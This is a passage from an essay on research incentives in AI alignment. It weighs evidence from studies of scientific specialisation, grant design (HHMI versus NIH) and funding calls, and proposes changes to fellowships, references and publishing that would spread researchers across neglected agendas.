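Waiting to switch is better only if s is above 54%. Over five years, the threshold rises to 94% because only two years remain after the switch, so people who expect powerful AI soon have less reason to wait.

### Does specialisation lock people in?

Deep learning displaced older statistical methods in machine learning after 2012. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at the top conferences in the previous decade. Those who had already been successful, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly. Scientists who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers but, after the shift, received fewer citations for them. Most made only a moderate change of direction, although citations per author kept rising the further people moved.

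Success made people slower to move, which is a problem for anyone planning to switch after succeeding. Staying was also rational in a way, because it let them keep publishing. But the pattern isn't universal. Bao and colleagues mention research in which senior geologists adopted plate tectonics, the theory that grew out of continental drift, faster than their juniors. They suggest that experience and a secure career may have helped the senior geologists.

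How far researchers have to move to reach a new topic probably matters more than how specialised they are. In high-energy physics, *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that scientists tend to change topics in ways that limit how much they have to learn. Large moves have drawbacks even at the start of a research career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang et al., 2026) found that students who changed discipline when they began a PhD were 12.9 percentage points less likely to graduate, and that they didn't publish better work on average or at the top end.

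Most moves within alignment are smaller than a change of discipline. Someone who has trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can quickly learn to train linear probes, and several people who left SAE research moved to closely related work. Moving from interpretability to mathematical theory is much closer to changing discipline. Building credentials in one agenda first may therefore work well for researchers who later move to a neighbouring agenda, and badly for those who move to theory, which has far fewer people.

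### Are the incentives an excuse?

In *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni criticizes scientists who admit to poor practices but blame the system. Yarkoni argues that this could excuse anything. Diederik Stapel, who confessed to inventing the data behind more than 50 publications, blamed the pressure to publish, and almost nobody accepted that excuse. Yarkoni also thinks the incentives are weaker than people assume, and that cutting corners might raise a student's chance of a permanent research post from 7% to 11%, but not from 3% to 80%.

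At least half a dozen early-career researchers had told Yarkoni that they would do better once they were established, but Yarkoni knew of none who had followed through. New faculty members still needed tenure, and once they had it, their students needed jobs.

Yarkoni was writing about shoddy research, not choice of topic. Joining a popular agenda is not misconduct and may be the right decision, so the charge of cheating colleagues doesn't apply here. But the point about postponement is still relevant, and it fits what Bao and colleagues found in machine learning.

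The usual objection to widening the portfolio is that junior researchers bear the risk. If an unusual project fails, a senior researcher still has a job, while a fellow may have to leave the field. In an essay for Undark (2025), a scientist trained in computational biology recalls being met with confusion over a study of US prisons, and cites research showing a formal penalty for moving outside one's expertise. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Rethinking Researcher Assessment and Incentives at U.S. Academic Institutions* (2026), Julie Risien of Oregon State University said that work across disciplines involves considerable professional, social and personal risk.

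The two sides disagree partly about numbers that neither has for alignment. Yarkoni's percentages are guesses. A fellow can reasonably accept an unpopular topic if it lowers their chances in the job market by four percentage points, but not if it decides whether they get an interview. MATS gives less weight to distant research experience, which suggests that the penalty for switching could be large at the application stage. But even if juniors have a good excuse for choosing popular topics, the senior people who write references and choose fellows have a much weaker one, because their own jobs don't depend on the next paper and their decisions create the juniors' incentives.

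### What mentors and programmes can change

A fellowship can reserve places for neglected agendas. MATS has already gone against demand by cutting interpretability's share of places. A programme with 120 fellows could reserve 12 places for agendas with few researchers, even if that meant rejecting applicants for popular streams who had higher scores. The fellows in those places would need mentors who understand their topic and jobs afterwards, so reserving places does little without money for the following year or two.

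Programmes could also change how they choose mentors. IFP, a US think tank, proposes that science agencies run randomised trials of "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer get a proposal funded even if the others dislike it, and compare how novel and influential the funded projects are. A golden ticket would let a MATS advisor admit a mentor who scored 10, 9, 4 and 3, when the average score would leave the decision to MATS's discretion. An advisor could also use the ticket to admit a friend, so there is good reason to run the trial first.

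Mentors can credit well-run failures when they write references. FQxI's *Risky Business* observes that even forgiving peers will prefer a paper to a story about a risk that didn't work out. A reference can make the story more useful by explaining what the fellow tested, how quickly they found the problem and whether other people can rely on the result. This could matter more in alignment than elsewhere, because alignment employers trust references from people they know more than they trust publications. But a mentor can call any failed project well run, and an employer can't easily check. Asking the fellow to publish the failure would make the mentor's claim easier to check.

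Junior researchers may be reluctant to report failed projects, because an exposed mistake can damage more than one paper. According to *The Retraction Penalty*, the average retracted paper lost 2.88 citations a year. When researchers had not reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers together lost another 2.36. A failed project is not a retraction, but a fellow who expects people to treat the two alike has a reason not to report one.

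Requiring an early comparison with a baseline is probably the easiest change. Most of the tests in which SAEs lost to simple methods came out a year or more after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, though researchers could have run linear probes from the start. A programme could ask every fellow who proposes a new method to run the simplest existing one within the first two weeks. The danger is that good methods often lose to their rivals at first, as deep learning did for decades. The programme should therefore require fellows only to report the comparison, whatever the result.

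Changing formal promotion criteria can affect who gets promoted. Worcester Polytechnic Institute, a US university, spent four years redesigning its promotion rules to recognise more kinds of scholarship, as long as the work was public, open to criticism and useful to other scholars. At the workshop, its former president Laurie Leshin said that three times as many faculty members won promotion in the three years after the change as in the three years before, and six times as many women. The increase may have had other causes, such as a larger group of people ready for promotion, and the figures don't show whether anyone chose a different research topic.

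### Longer grants and room to fail

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, on targeting genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and it later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. He wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had not produced strong results in time.

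*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares funding from the NIH with funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit. Standard NIH grants last three to five years, pay for specified projects and are hard to renew after a failure. HHMI funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at first. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their funding get two years to wind down.

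The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group began with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in similar fields, who mostly relied on NIH funding. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists. In the main estimates, they compared how each group's output changed over time.

| Outcome after appointment | HHMI scientists compared with similar prize winners |
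|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | 55% more |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | 97% more |
| Papers that did worse than their own previous worst | 35% more |
| Overlap between the topics of their old and new papers | About 10% less |

HHMI did not appoint people at random, so its committees may just have been good at spotting future stars. The increase in failures counts against this explanation, because picking likely successes should not lead to more failures. The shift in topics also fits the idea that secure funding encourages people to explore. But HHMI scientists had more money too, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants.

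HHMI investigators' output pulled ahead only four to five years after appointment, which is a long time in alignment. About 15% of them lost their appointment after the first term, and 28% of the rest after the second, so roughly six in ten would keep it through both. HHMI also chose people around the time of a tenure decision, often after they had published a major paper, and paid for detailed reviews by leading scientists. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that a much larger programme could keep up that quality. Alignment has only a few dozen grant-makers, so it would reach this limit quickly.

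In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 US professors to imagine receiving a grant of a random size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and a random length, from two to ten years. From a list of five, each professor chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants made professors more likely to say they would expand their current projects and less likely to say they would start new ones.

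In Myers and Tham's survey of professors, changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% shifted their chance of choosing a given research strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 to make the grant a year longer. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design matters more for who applies than for what recipients do. Only about 3% of the people they contacted completed the survey, and respondents may not act as they say they would.

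The two studies are reasonably compatible. HHMI changed many things at once for people with good prospects, while Myers and Tham changed one thing at a time for ordinary professors. Myers and Tham also found that a longer grant did not make untenured professors bolder, which supports the argument that juniors can't take risks. For fellows and independent researchers, a promise of support after failure might do more than an extra year of funding. Suppose a funder doesn't renew three in ten of its two-year grants and pays six months of wind-down money, at the same monthly rate, after each of those. The average grant then costs 7.5% more, and a researcher whose unusual project fails has half a year to find another job.

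FQxI considers the more drastic idea of paying scientists by the hour, like lawyers, which would protect them when a project fails. Academic scientists would probably hate the supervision this would involve.

### Paying people to change topic

Funders can also try paying researchers to work on a neglected topic. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH calls for research on particular subjects to estimate how much this costs. As Dinerstein (2019) explains in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, Myers compared the wording of scientists' earlier abstracts with the aims of each call and looked at who applied.

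An early version of the paper, whose abstract is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000. A move of that size is a small change in practice. Dinerstein's example is a researcher who switches to a vaccine for a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach. Dinerstein also gives a premium of about 65%, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase, so the price is uncertain. The published abstract gives no figure but still describes the switching costs as large.

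Similarity to their earlier work affected whether scientists applied much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a call affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Crowding also pushes people away, as Kitcher's model assumes, since Dinerstein reports that scientists wanted about $80,000 more for each additional competitor.

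Myers found that the extra cost may be worth it, because more productive scientists pursue these grants. But the switch to a new topic may not last. In Dinerstein's account of the early version, many recipients returned to their old interests when the award ended. Funders can't fully control the topic even during a grant. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction*, based on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, found that projects commonly change between funding and publication because of chance findings, failures and curiosity.

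Most alignment fellows lack the laboratories and years of specialised work that these NIH scientists had, so it should cost much less to interest them in a neglected agenda before they specialise. Funders can also cheaply recruit people whose work already fits such an agenda, as the Alignment Project did with economists. A funder could learn how much its preferences distort proposals by asking recipients, in an anonymous survey, what share of their grant they would spend on something else if they were free to choose.

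### Publishing what didn't work

When a conference or journal accepts negative results, as forums already do, researchers lose less if a risky project fails. A journal can go further and accept a study's plan before anyone knows the results. This suits experiments with a precise question better than open-ended exploration.

It is hard to find evidence that this changes which topics researchers choose. The closest is research cited by Bao and colleagues, which shows that journal reviewers and editors, unlike grant panels, tend to favour novel papers. They also describe how specialists founded ICLR in 2013 as a deep learning conference, and it became one of the field's top three within a few years. A separate venue can therefore help a minority approach build credibility, although its reviewers may share the same blind spots.

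Rewarding negative results might draw more people to popular agendas. The finding that SAEs lose to simple probes attracted attention because so many people were working on SAEs. A careful account of why an obscure method failed would interest far fewer readers, so a junior researcher who wanted credit for a negative result would do best to test a popular method. Such tests are useful, but they don't spread people across more agendas. Reviewers at the big conferences would also have even more to read.

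### What the field could lose

Spreading people out helps only if agendas can make progress with few people. With ten researchers and ten equally promising agendas, the formula from the invented example gives 1.54 times as many expected successes when each agenda gets one researcher as when all ten work on the same one. Under Kitcher's formula for methods that need a team of ten, spreading out gives little more than a quarter as many. When agendas need teams that large, a funder who wants variety would do better to pick two or three neglected agendas and staff them properly.

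Some agendas are neglected because they are bad, and the very novel grant proposals that reviewers marked down in Boudreau's study may have been less promising. If a programme reserves a place for a bad idea, it gives up a good project, and the fellow may leave with skills that few employers want. Asking applicants what result would persuade them to stop could filter out some weak ideas without requiring quick success.

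Rewarding unusual work also encourages applicants to make ordinary work look unusual. The boundaries between agendas are loose, so an applicant can make a standard interpretability project sound neglected by renaming it. Counting rare combinations of keywords, as Boudreau's team did, would be just as easy to exploit once applicants knew about the measure. Papers and benchmark scores have well-known flaws, but strangers can inspect them. Experts are harder to fool with a new label, but relying on their judgement gives more power to the same small group of mentors and grant-makers whose tastes helped to make some agendas popular.
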